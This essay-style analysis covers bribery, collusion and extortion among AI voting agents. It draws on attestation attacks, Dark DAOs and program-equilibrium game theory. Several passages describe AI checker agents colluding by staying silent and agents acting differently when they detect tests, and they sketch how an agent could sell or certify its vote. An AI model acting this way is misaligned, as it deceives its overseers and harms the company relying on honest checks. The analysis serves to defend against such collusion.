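The messaging service Signal lets people deny what they wrote, and Gunn and colleagues used attestation to defeat this protection. When Alice writes to Bob, Signal authenticates her message with a key that both of them can compute, much like the shared key above. Bob knows the message is hers, but he could have forged it, so his record of the conversation proves nothing to a sceptical journalist. Gunn and colleagues moved Bob's side of the cryptography into trusted hardware, which then certified the conversation. Bob could no longer have forged the record, so it would convince anyone who trusted the hardware's manufacturer, even years later.

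Alice would not notice anything. Gunn and colleagues prove that the same technique works undetectably on any protocol that authenticates the sender and does not itself use trusted hardware. One student with no experience of Intel's trusted hardware built their prototype in less than three months. To use it publicly, an attacker would also need a developer key approved by Intel, but Gunn and colleagues think someone with enough resources could overcome that obstacle.

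Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to online voting. If a voter's device can tell that a final vote for a certain candidate has gone through, the device can generally prove this to a buyer, so the voting system is not receipt-free. Letting people vote again may not help, because the hardware can lock the voter out of her account after the first vote.

Attestation also weakens the cryptographic methods that depend on nobody believing the voter's account. For example, if trusted hardware chose and certified the swaps in the billiard-ball test, a film of the test would be good evidence even to a stranger. An agent that registered to vote from inside such hardware might also be able to certify which of its credentials was real.

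Trusted hardware can sometimes restore deniability too. Before a conversation starts, Bob's device can certify to Alice that it will never issue a certificate about the conversation, or that Bob's keys also exist outside the hardware, where he could use them to forge messages. This protects Alice from an attacker who can change only the software on Bob's device, but not from one with physical access, who can add more trusted hardware. Gunn and colleagues prove that there is no defence against an attacker with physical access unless messages stop showing who sent them.

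An operator usually has that kind of access to its own machines. The company could have the legal department's computer certify that it would produce no receipts, but a department that wanted to sell its vote could install more hardware. The company therefore has a strong reason to run the voting agents itself.

### Renting out a vote

A certificate proves that the legal agent obeyed, but the agent still has to trust the supplier to pay. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built a working system for buying votes in decentralised organisations, in which a seller gets paid if, and only if, the buyer gets the vote. The buyer gains no control over anything else the seller owns, and outsiders cannot tell which members have sold their votes. The paper calls the system a *Dark DAO*, a term from a 2018 blog post about groups that secretly buy such votes.

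The system depends on *key encumbrance*, which means attaching enforceable rules to a key's use. Trusted hardware holds the seller's key and lets the buyer use it for the vote in question and the seller use it for everything else. The payment and the vote now depend on each other, which was not true of the bribe in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

It was also cheap. Excluding the bribe, setting up the system cost about two cents at October 2023 prices, and the four transactions a vote seller had to make cost about a third of a cent in total.

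However, the prototype did not defeat a secret ballot, because it targeted Snapshot, a voting platform that published every vote after voting closed. Buyers could already see how people had voted. The hardware guaranteed payment, hid who had taken part and stopped sellers from changing their votes before the deadline. The case that hardware can also defeat receipt-free voting rests on work by Gunn and colleagues.

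Austgen and colleagues also assumed ideal hardware, without setup mistakes or *side channels*, which are leaks through things such as timing or memory use patterns. Under these assumptions, someone investigating a Dark DAO could identify vote sellers only by buying votes, which would put more money into the market they were trying to close. A Dark DAO might also prove publicly that it controlled at least 10% of the votes, just to make members doubt the result.

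Austgen and colleagues did not think Dark DAOs were a threat at the time, because a few large holders controlled most organisations and a briber could approach them directly. The supplier in the example also has to win over only a few voters, but it still needs to assure them that they will be paid, and a Dark DAO could do that for very little money. The prototype was awkward for ordinary users, so the researchers built a simpler version that hid less information. AI agents could probably manage the original, since the difficulty was in setting up accounts and following technical steps.

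### Proving that a key is free

A company that gives the legal agent a voting key cannot safely assume that the agent alone decides how to use it. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a digital wallet that puts hidden rules on the use of its keys, so several people can share or rent what looks from outside like one person's account.

Such rules also undermine designated-verifier proofs. A proof of this kind convinces the voter because only she or the authority could have made it, and she knows that she did not. Nobody else should believe it, since she could have forged it with her own key. But if trusted hardware holds her key and its rules forbid forgery, she can certify this to a buyer, who then has the same reason to believe the proof as she does.

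*DAO Decentralization* describes a possible defence called a proof of *complete knowledge*. The proof shows that a key's owner has seen the whole key, or could have shown it to someone else. Once a key has existed outside the hardware, the owner may have kept a copy, so rules inside the hardware cannot control it. A voting system could therefore refuse any key that comes without such a proof. The proofs may use trusted hardware in mobile phones, so this defence does not remove the need to trust a manufacturer.

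A legal agent that passed this test could still sell its vote more simply by giving the supplier's agent the whole key. The test therefore needs to be combined with a way for the agent to escape, such as a fake credential or an unseen change of key. The combination could work well because, even with a perfect certificate of an approval, the supplier's agent could not rule out that the legal agent had used another copy of its key to replace that vote.

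A company might want to run the agent entirely inside trusted hardware for privacy. Nobody outside would then have seen the key, so the agent could not pass the test unless the hardware allowed it to export the key.

### What agent systems do by default

Developers of systems for trade between agents mostly want actions to be easy to prove. In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) set out 17 groups of requirements for markets in which agents hire and pay each other. They treat one of these, *non-repudiation*, as essential for every kind of task, so that nobody can later deny a consequential action. They also want evidence that lets others replay the parts of a decision that involve no randomness. Their list includes confidentiality and resistance to collusion, but not receipt-freeness.

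Of the 12 systems that Sun and colleagues examined, eight partially supported verifiable evidence and none fully supported it. To remedy a common failure, they propose releasing payment only when a receipt shows that the work meets the agreed conditions. This protects an honest buyer from paying for bad work, but a briber would want the same arrangement when buying votes.

One of the 12 is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed *mandates* to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Sun and colleagues class these as verifiable payment credentials, and note that they show permission to pay but not whether the seller did the work. The supplier has a legitimate reason to check that the company authorised the purchase, and a single signature on behalf of the whole company can prove this without revealing the panel's votes. If each approving agent signed the mandate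 instead, the signatures would show how all seven had voted.

Other researchers want agents to prove things about their own programs. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) points out that many methods for getting AI agents to cooperate assume that each can verify which code or parameters the others are running. Blockchains and cryptographic proofs could make this possible. In 2023, cryptographic proofs could handle neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. A proof that a particular model approved a particular contract would be a receipt even if it revealed nothing else about the model, and would require no trusted hardware.

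An agent that doesn't want to reveal its parameters to everyone might ask a mediator to vouch for them. Sun and colleagues warn that the mediator could take a bribe to lie, and that no single agent would have evidence of the lie. Agents that only wanted privacy could therefore end up with less reliable promises from each other.

Vitalik Buterin's February 2026 proposal gives more weight to secrecy. According to a CoinDesk report carried by MEXC, he suggested that members of decentralised organisations use personal language models that vote on routine matters and alert them only to important ones. Zero-knowledge proofs would show that a member was entitled to vote without revealing the member's identity or choice. This is meant to guard against bribery and coercion, and to stop small voters from copying large ones. The agents would handle private data inside trusted hardware or through *multi-party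 computation*, in which several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing all the inputs.

Hiding votes from observers does not stop a voter from proving how they voted. The owner of a personal voting agent who wanted to sell its vote could run the agent in trusted hardware that certified its instructions to the buyer. The same hardware that keeps the owner's data from leaking could therefore also produce the receipt. Buterin's own earlier proposal, MACI, addresses this problem by letting voters change their keys in secret, and a system of AI voters would probably need something similar.

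### A separate channel for the deciding vote

The designs that follow are inferences from voting systems and trusted hardware, and a company would probably need to combine them.

The attack on online voting requires a device that can determine the final vote. Gunn and colleagues mention randomised paper ballots as an exception, because the device does not have the information on the paper. A company could similarly hide the final vote from the agent that talks to suppliers. The legal agent would read the contract, deal with the supplier's agent and submit a provisional vote. The head of the department, or a small program that has no contact with suppliers, could then replace this vote without telling the legal agent. The legal agent could certify everything it had done but could not prove which vote had counted.

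An agent's certificate can be useful to the supplier even if the department can replace the agent's provisional vote. If departments replace one provisional vote in a hundred at random, the certificate is still right 99% of the time. It becomes worthless only if departments that take bribes are likely to keep the money and then vote as they originally wanted. This requires the head of the department to be willing to break the deal, which the British experiment with mock vote buying suggests is not certain.

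This design also assumes that the supplier cannot watch the second channel and that nothing on it issues certificates. The head would need a secret that the agent does not hold. Otherwise, a supplier that had copied the agent's memory could cast the final vote itself. The company must also hide whether a replacement took place, or the supplier could pay on the condition that none did.

### A count that nobody can watch

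In MACI, the operator who counts the votes can see all of them. Trusted hardware could replace the operator. It would certify to all seven departments that it was running a program that published only the decision, kept no log and issued no certificates about individual votes. This assumes that the manufacturer is honest, the hardware has no exploitable leaks and nobody with physical access can break into it.

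Another option is to count the votes while they are still encrypted. Aragon's *Extending Privacy in Governance* announces such a system, developed with a company called Enclave. It uses *homomorphic encryption*, which lets computers calculate with encrypted data, along with multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs that the count is correct. Aragon says that, unlike in MACI, no single operator holds the keys. But if enough operators worked together, they could decrypt individual votes, and in most such systems nobody could detect it. Aragon calls the voting protocol coercion-resistant but does not say by which definition.

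In theory, *program obfuscation* could remove the need for operators. It turns a program into a form that anyone can run but nobody can understand, so the program could contain the key to the votes and reveal only the result. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that researchers have shown that a version of this is possible under reasonable assumptions. With cautious settings, though, running it would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Buterin thinks researchers and AI tools could now make it much faster.

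Even if the count is secret, the legal agent can still certify the ballot it sent in. The secret count must therefore be combined with the separate channel, so that the certified ballot may not be the one that counted.

### Keys that no operator holds alone

A company can also divide a key into shares, so that several parties must cooperate to use it. In *HOT Protocol*, each computer keeps its share of a signing key in trusted hardware and regularly certifies that it is running the right program. An attacker would have to defeat the hardware and obtain enough shares to use the key.

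Dividing a key helps only if the parties holding the shares are independent. Suppose five parties hold shares of the key that decrypts the votes, and any three can use it. If each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%. If all five rent their computers from one cloud provider that can read their shares, and that provider has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the risk rises to 10%.

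Dividing the agents' voting keys would conflict with proofs of complete knowledge, because nobody would hold a whole key. Austgen and colleagues list multi-party computation, alongside trusted hardware, as a way to encumber keys. The company has to choose between two approaches. It can make sure that each agent has its whole key, so that no briber can encumber the key, and rely on fake credentials or later votes if the agent gives the key away. Or it can encumber the keys itself before any briber does, by keeping them in hardware it controls that uses them only to cast votes.

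The second approach may suit software better than people, because a company can provide the machines its agents run on. The legal agent could not sell a key it never held, or lock that key into a Dark DAO. It could still prove what request it sent to the company's hardware, so the company would also need a way to replace votes secretly. This all assumes that the company's own administrators cannot be bribed. If an outside firm hosts a department's agent, the company would have to keep the voting key and the final vote on its own machines, where neither the department nor the host could record them.

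## What can agents agree on when they can, or cannot, read each other's programs?

If the company keeps the legal agent's final vote on its own machines, the supplier's agent cannot check how the legal agent voted. But if the supplier's agent could read the legal agent's whole program before the vote, it could work out what the legal agent was going to do and make its own move depend on that. Game theorists have studied which agreements become possible when programs can read each other, and which fail when they cannot.

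### Programs that recognise a copy

Tennenholtz introduced a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Player A's program receives the text of player B's program and outputs a move for A, and B's program does the same with A's. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

A program is stored as a file, so another program can compare it with other files. Suppose A and B, who are deciding whether to share their disk space, both submit this program: "If the other program is an exact copy of this one, share. Otherwise, withhold." The files match, so both share and each gets 2. If B submits anything else, A's program withholds, and B gets 0 by withholding or −1 by sharing, both worse than 2. B would get 3 by withholding while A shared, but B can't get that payoff here, because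 A shares only if B submits the same program, which also shares.

Two programs that always withhold are an equilibrium too, so reading each other's programs makes cooperation possible without making it certain.

The same method would make the bribe work. The legal agent and the supplier's agent could both submit the same program, which checks whether the other side's file is identical. The legal agent's copy would approve and the supplier's agent's copy would pay only if the files matched, so neither agent would have to trust the other to keep its word.

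Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with a clique of programs identical to itself. Requiring an exact copy is fragile, however, because one extra space in B's otherwise identical file would make both programs withhold. The programmers could add a list of other acceptable programs, but they would have to decide in advance which to include.

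### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program might run the other program to see what it does. Cooper and colleagues study such programs and find them less fragile, because they respond the same way to any two programs that act alike. In the simplest version, though, A's program would run B's, which would run A's, and neither would ever finish.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will share. It shares if it finds one and otherwise withholds. As long as its system of logic proves only true statements, FairBot never shares with a program that withholds, so no program can take advantage of it.

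When two FairBots meet, both share, though this result is less obvious. Each shares only if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular, and their instructions seem consistent with either both sharing or both withholding.

1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs share.
2. A's program can use it to prove that B's will share, so A's program shares. B's program shares for the same reason.
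3. It follows that if there is a proof that both share, then both share. The logic system can prove this conditional statement just from the text of the two programs.
4. *Löb's theorem*, a result from 1955, says that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.
5. There is therefore a proof that both programs share. Each program finds it and shares.

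The fourth step is surprising. Löb's theorem shows that a logic system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that when the statement is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The outcome depends on what a program does when it finds a proof. Suppose a program shares unless it can prove that the other will withhold. Two copies of this program both withhold, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot. The proof is the same as for two FairBots, with the moves swapped. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when this program meets FairBot. FairBot withholds and the other program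 shares, because swapping "share" and "withhold" turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves, and FairBot never shares with a program that withholds.

Real programs cannot search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) showed that two FairBots that can only search for proofs up to a length limit still share if the limit is high enough. If the limit is too low for them to complete any proof, both withhold. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

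FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, which makes them more useful to a briber than exact copies. The supplier's agent would not have to give the legal agent a file to submit. Each could use its own program, as long as the supplier's agent could prove that the legal agent would approve, and the legal agent could prove that the supplier's agent would pay.

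FairBot also shares with a program that always shares, although it would get 3 instead of 2 by withholding. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, to take that extra payoff. PrudentBot shares only if it can prove both that the other program will share with it and that the other program would withhold from one that always withholds. It shares with FairBot and with copies of itself, but withholds from programs that always share. Being readable can therefore hurt an agent that cooperates with everyone.

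These proofs are about short programs with known texts. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, say that an agent can't interpret another agent's neural network by reading its weights. They suggest that agents write their strategies as ordinary code, which language models can interpret approximately. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also has language models play games with strategies written as code. Even for ordinary code, no general method can work out what every possible program will do.

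An agent also needs to know that the program it reads is the one the other side will run. The cryptographic proofs discussed earlier could show this, but Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that most working systems instead watched for cheating and punished it. Punishment is cheaper but fails when the gain from cheating once exceeds the penalty. The researchers mention incidents in which people exploited such an imbalance, causing losses of $20 million.

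### Almost any bargain can hold

Players can make conditional commitments by using programs that read each other. A conditional commitment binds a player to an action that depends on what the other has committed to. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma but an unconditional one cannot. If A promises to share whatever B does, B does best by withholding. Similarly, if the supplier binds itself to pay the legal department regardless of the vote, the legal agent has no reason to approve.

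*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and a spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gains nothing because the other spouse's lawyer becomes aggressive too.

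The flexible lawyer's behaviour depends on what kind of lawyer the other side has hired, not on what that lawyer does. This avoids commitments that contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues therefore require every commitment to specify a definite action for each commitment the other side could make. They also let players stay out of the arrangement and make an ordinary move.

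They then prove that, for any two-player game with a finite number of moves, one set of such commitments can support every bargain that is possible in the game and gives each player, on average, at least the amount that the other player cannot prevent them from getting. Economists call results of this type *folk theorems*. In a well-known one, players can sustain the same range of bargains by meeting repeatedly, but with verifiable conditional commitments they need to play only once.

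In the disk-space game, either player can guarantee itself at least 0 by withholding. Both can therefore commit to sharing, which gives them 2 each. But the theorem also covers a bargain in which they toss a fair coin. On heads both share, and on tails B shares while A withholds. A gets 2 or 3, an average of 2.5, and B gets 2 or −1, an average of 0.5. B does much worse than if both always shared, but still better than the 0 it would get without a bargain.

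The players can toss the coin themselves. In the proof, each player's commitment contains the bargain the player wants, a random number between 0 and 1, and a move to make if the players name different bargains. If they name the same bargain, the commitments add the two random numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to determine the outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3, which could count as heads because it is below 0.5. If one player picks its number at random, the other cannot influence the result. A player who names a different bargain triggers the other's fallback move, which in this game is to withhold.

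The theorem does not show which bargain the players will choose. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with a large pile of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. The buyer and seller would probably have to talk first. Whichever side can insist on its own contract might then get most of the gain, even though both sign voluntarily. Conditional commitments can also include threats, which may be one way to insist on a contract.

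Some of these bargains harm outsiders. Kalai and colleagues mention shops that promise to match any competitor's price. If every shop makes this promise, none can attract customers by cutting its price, so they can all charge as much as a monopolist would. The theorem extends to larger groups if the members can coordinate to punish anyone who breaks the bargain. The seven voting agents could therefore use verifiable commitments to trade approvals in ways that harm the company.

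All these results assume that each side can see the other's commitment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing commitments or source code may be impractical for agents. Kalai and colleagues did not settle what happens when commitments are only partly visible, and reported that earlier research on hired agents had given conflicting answers.

### Changes that nobody can detect

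Duclaux and colleagues answer part of that question. In their model, a program receives a *belief*, which lists the programs the other player might have submitted and gives a probability for each, so it might not know the other program's full text. The *transparency level* measures how much of the uncertainty about the other program this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. More precisely, for any program the player might submit, any information that program might receive and any move the player might prefer, there must be a replacement program that makes the preferred move on receiving that information, while the other side receives exactly the same information as before.

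Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the Nash equilibria of the original game. The theorem covers *pure* equilibria, in which players do not choose at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is that both players withhold.

To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium, with A's making move a and B's making move b. Let x be A's best move against b.

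1. Replace A's program with one that makes move x but looks the same to B's program. Undetectable deviations guarantee that such a program exists.
2. B's program receives the same information as before, so it still makes move b.
3. A now gets the payoff from x against b. The original programs were in equilibrium, so this cannot be more than A was getting from a.
4. Move a is therefore also a best move against b. By the same argument, b is a best move against a, so the two moves are a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

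The theorem also holds in the other direction. If a and b form a Nash equilibrium, the players can submit programs that always make those moves. Neither player can change the other's move by submitting a different program, so neither can gain by switching programs.

In the disk-space game, suppose both programs share and each player gets 2. If A replaces its program with one that looks the same but withholds, B's program still shares and A gets 3. B can make the same switch, so sharing is not stable.

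The bribe fails even if only one player can deviate undetectably. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such a player always ends up making its best response to the other player's move. In the bribery table, the legal agent's best response is to refuse, and the supplier can avoid paying without getting anything in return by submitting a program that never pays. So the legal agent refuses and the supplier keeps its money, even if the legal agent can read the supplier's whole program. A company that wants to protect its voting agents therefore does not have to restrict what suppliers reveal about themselves.

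### How this resembles a secret ballot

In a receipt-free vote, an agent can refuse while the supplier's agent sees exactly what it would have seen after an approval. The refusal is an undetectable deviation, so p = q in the incentive model and no bribe is large enough to work. Duclaux and colleagues relate their theorem to Holmström's informativeness principle rather than to voting, so the comparison with receipt-freeness is an inference. The two settings differ in three important ways.

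A receipt is evidence of what an agent has already done, while the theorem concerns what one agent can learn about another's program before either acts. Even if a supplier's agent could not verify the legal agent's vote afterwards, it might still get the vote it wanted if it could read the legal agent's program beforehand and be sure that the legal agent would run it unchanged. Receipt-freeness would not help if that program allowed only one way of voting.

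The theorem also assumes a fixed flow of information, so neither player can choose to reveal more. Receipt-freeness, however, has to hold even when an agent wants to prove how it voted. If the legal agent could show its program to the supplier's agent and prove that the program was genuine, its deviations would become detectable.

Finally, the theorem applies only if the other side sees no difference at all. The supplier always learns whether the purchase went ahead, so the theorem does not rule out bribes that depend on the result.

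Testing an agent may reveal less about its program than it appears to. Suppose the supplier's agent sends the legal agent 100 practice contracts and the legal agent approves them all. It could still refuse the real contract if it could tell that this one was not a test. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters such behaviour only if an agent cannot distinguish tests from real use, and that safety evaluations of AI models face the same problem. This uncertainty helps the company against bribers but makes it harder for the company to check its own agents.

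### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues simulated cases between complete secrecy and complete transparency, using eight programs and the payoffs from the disk-space game. One program always shares, one always withholds, four decide by running the other program against test opponents, and two search for proofs.

The researchers calculated the equilibria at each transparency level. They also simulated populations in which programs met at random and those that earned more than average became more common. With full transparency, all 1,000 populations ended up cooperating completely. Mutual withholding was still an equilibrium, but no population settled on it. The version of FairBot with a limit on proof length survived in every population, usually alongside programs that were easier to exploit.

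With partial transparency, each program also had a *caution* setting. At a caution of 0.8, a program shares only if it assigns at least 80% probability to the other program being one it would share with. The researchers tried two kinds of information. Programs are hard to tell apart under behavioural information if they act alike, and under syntactic information if their code has a similar structure. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a transparency level of 0.5 removes as much uncertainty as one and a half answers.

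The table shows the lowest transparency level at which an equilibrium with full cooperation existed.

| Caution | Behavioural information | Syntactic information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, both players withheld in every equilibrium at a transparency level of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended up withholding, although in a few narrow ranges they cycled between programs and cooperated about 20% of the time. At a caution of 1, a program shares only if it is certain, so cooperation required full transparency.

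If real agents behaved like this, leaked information could make no difference until the amount crossed a threshold and made collusion stable. Halving what a company's agents know about each other would therefore not necessarily halve their collusion. The kind of information would matter too. At a transparency level of 0.5 and a caution of 0.8, information about behaviour was enough for cooperation but information about code was not.

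We can infer little about real agents from the particular thresholds, because the simulations covered only toy programs in a single game. The results also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. The researchers constructed each belief so that programs closer to the true one got a higher probability, which makes the true program the most likely on the list at any transparency level above 0. Programs that assumed the most likely program was the true one could therefore play as they would with full transparency, even at levels far below the thresholds. The experiment shows how much information cautious programs need, but a cleverer program might manage with less.

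The results also depend on an unsolved problem in logic. To predict another program's move, FairBot sometimes has to prove that a search for a proof will fail. Nobody knows whether such a proof would fit within the length limit on the search itself. This affects two of the 36 pairings of the eight programs. The thresholds in the table assume that the proof does not fit. If it does, programs still cooperate fully at high transparency, but at the higher caution settings they can also cooperate in some separate ranges of low transparency. Reducing transparency could then move agents from a range where they cannot collude into one where they can. Duclaux and colleagues have not proved that more transparency always makes more cooperation possible, even in their own model.

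### When the view is slightly wrong

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, considered games in which one player commits to a move first and the other responds to what it sees. He found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of moving first.

For example, suppose a supplier decides whether to assign an engineer to a customer, and the customer then decides whether to sign a large or a small contract. The payoffs are as follows, the supplier's first:

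| | Large contract | Small contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineer assigned** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **No engineer** | 6, −1 | 4, 0 |

If the customer can see whether the supplier has assigned an engineer, it signs a large contract if so and a small one if not. The supplier gets 5 by assigning an engineer and 4 otherwise, so it assigns one. If the customer can't see this, the supplier saves 1 by not assigning an engineer, whichever contract it expects. The customer anticipates this and signs a small contract, so the supplier gets 4.

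Now suppose the customer is wrong 1% of the time about whether it sees an engineer. If the supplier is certain to assign an engineer, a customer that sees none should conclude that it has made a mistake and sign the large contract anyway. But then the supplier can leave out the engineer and get 6, so the two cannot settle on an engineer and a large contract. In the only equilibrium without random choices, the supplier assigns no engineer and the customer signs a small contract, as if it could not observe the supplier's choice at all.

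van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding random choices. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a *mixed* equilibrium, in which players choose partly at random, whose outcome is close to that with perfect observation when the noise is small. In the example, the supplier assigns an engineer 99% of the time. A customer that sees an engineer signs the large contract. One that sees no engineer can't tell whether the supplier has cheated or its own observation is wrong, because the two are equally likely, and it signs the large contract about 49% of the time. The supplier gets 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation.

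Researchers disagree about which equilibrium to expect. In a laboratory test with people, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. By contrast, Schlag (2001) examined many models of learning and evolution and found that almost all of them allow the outcome in which the first mover has no advantage. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that in most games with more players, small noise still allows an outcome close to at least one of those possible without noise. Commitment may also keep its value if the observer can pay for a clearer view, as Pelosse (2024) found for contests in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*.

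In the incentive model, a company would gain little protection from bribery by adding a little noise to its agents' votes, although Bagwell's result might suggest that this would stop it. A signal that was wrong 1% of the time raised the price of a bribe only from 10 to about 10.2. The results differ because Bagwell's second player can ignore what it sees, whereas the briber in the incentive model has committed to paying whenever the signal is favourable.

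The same commitment would restore the deal between the supplier and its customer. Suppose the customer's program always signs a large contract when it detects an engineer and a small one when it doesn't. The supplier then gets an average of 4.98 if it assigns an engineer and 4.02 if it doesn't. A briber that pays through a program can make the same kind of commitment, so slight noise offers little protection against it. Protection is much stronger when a deviation is undetectable, because the signal then gives the program no information.

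### The same mathematics for cooperation and collusion

Duclaux and colleagues use mutual sharing in the Prisoner's Dilemma to represent collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. Suppose each agent earns a reward for reporting the other's mistakes, but both do better if neither reports anything. If both stay silent, they are cooperating with each other and colluding against the people who rely on the checks. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers of such systems should control how much the agents can learn about each other.

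The same advice would harm two companies that want to share disk space. They too would get 0 instead of 2 if either could secretly change its program, and Löb's theorem would help them cooperate just as it would help the silent checkers. The folk theorem applies equally to a fair trade, a price-fixing agreement and a bribe, because its proof, like the bribery table, includes only the payoffs of the players who make the bargain.

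## Does being unable to prove actions stop extortion or invite it?

Suppose that instead of offering a bribe, the supplier's agent threatens that the supplier will delete records it holds for the legal department unless the legal agent approves the purchase. Approving would cost the department $1,000, and losing the records would cost it $4,000. The sale is worth $3,000 to the supplier, and deleting the records would cost it $500 in lost business. Whether the threat succeeds depends on whether the legal agent can prove that it obeyed, whether the supplier can prove that it would carry out the threat, and whether the legal agent can prove that it would refuse.

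### When the target cannot prove obedience

Suppose first that the legal agent has the deciding vote and that votes are open. It approves, because losing 10 is better than losing 40. The supplier gains 30 and never has to delete anything.

If the vote is receipt-free and the published result reveals nothing about how the legal agent voted, the supplier can't make the deletion depend on that vote. The agent therefore refuses and saves 10, and only the supplier loses from the secrecy.

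But this protection covers only hidden acts, and the supplier can demand something visible instead. The department would give up almost 40 to keep its records. With open votes, the supplier could demand an approval plus 30 in cash, worth 60 to it in total. With secret votes, it could demand 40 in cash. Secrecy keeps the vote honest and the supplier gets 20 less, but the department loses 40 either way. To protect the department's money, the company would need other measures, such as removing the legal agent's power to make payments.

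The supplier could also order the legal agent to abstain, if the company reveals who voted. Or it could threaten to delete all seven departments' records if the purchase fails, which requires knowing only the decision. Suppose each department cares only about the outcome, and would lose 10 from the purchase and 40 from the deletion. Approving can then only help a department, whatever the others do, so all seven agents approve. A briber that paid only if the purchase was approved would have to compensate at least four departments, whereas the extorter pays nothing if the threat works.

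This threat is less effective against agents that mind voting wrongly. An agent that expects the other six to approve can refuse without putting its records at risk. If four agents reason this way, the purchase fails, and the supplier would have to delete seven customers' records, at a cost of 35, to carry out a threat that had already failed.

### When the extorter cannot prove the threat

Suppose the supplier's agent demands 30 in cash to leave the legal department's records alone, and the legal agent refuses. Deleting the records would now cost the supplier 5 and bring it nothing. If the legal agent expects the supplier to see this and back down, it has no reason to pay. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, found that when extorters cannot bind themselves in advance, a threat extracts no money if carrying it out would cost the extorter something.

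A threat is easier to believe when the extorter would gain by carrying it out. But the extorter can't commit to stopping once it is paid, so paying may not help. Shavell and Spier found that when the game has a fixed number of rounds, the victim pays nothing and the extorter carries out the threat. An extorter that could repeat its demand indefinitely might not carry out the threat, so that it can keep collecting.

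A program can provide the missing commitment. If the supplier's agent can prove that its program will delete the records unless it receives 30 by Friday, the legal agent does better to pay. Being unable to prove the threat therefore usually hurts the extorter, but it can also hurt the target if the threat is real. If the program exists but the supplier's agent cannot prove it, paying 30 to avoid a loss of 40 makes sense only if the legal agent thinks deletion is at least 75% likely. If the legal agent thinks deletion is less likely than that, it refuses, the program deletes the records, and the department loses 40 while the supplier loses 5.

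### When the target cannot prove it would refuse

Now suppose that the supplier can bind itself to carry out the threat, and that the legal agent's program either always gives in to threats or always refuses. The payoffs are as follows, the supplier's first:

| | Agent gives in | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier threatens** | 30, −30 | −5, −40 |
| **Supplier makes no threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

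If the supplier's agent can read the legal agent's program, it threatens the legal agent only if the program would give in. An agent that would refuse loses nothing, because it never receives a threat.

If the supplier's agent cannot read the program, it has to rely on how common refusal is. When a share r of agents refuse, the supplier earns an average of 30(1 − r) − 5r per threat, which is positive unless r is at least 6/7, or about 86%. If half of all agents refuse, the supplier threatens everyone and earns an average of 12.5 per threat. Agents that give in lose 30, as they would have if their programs were readable, but agents that refuse now lose 40 instead of nothing. Hiding policies therefore invites threats against agents that would resist them. If 90% of agents refused, however, secrecy would protect the other 10%, because the supplier could not pick them out.

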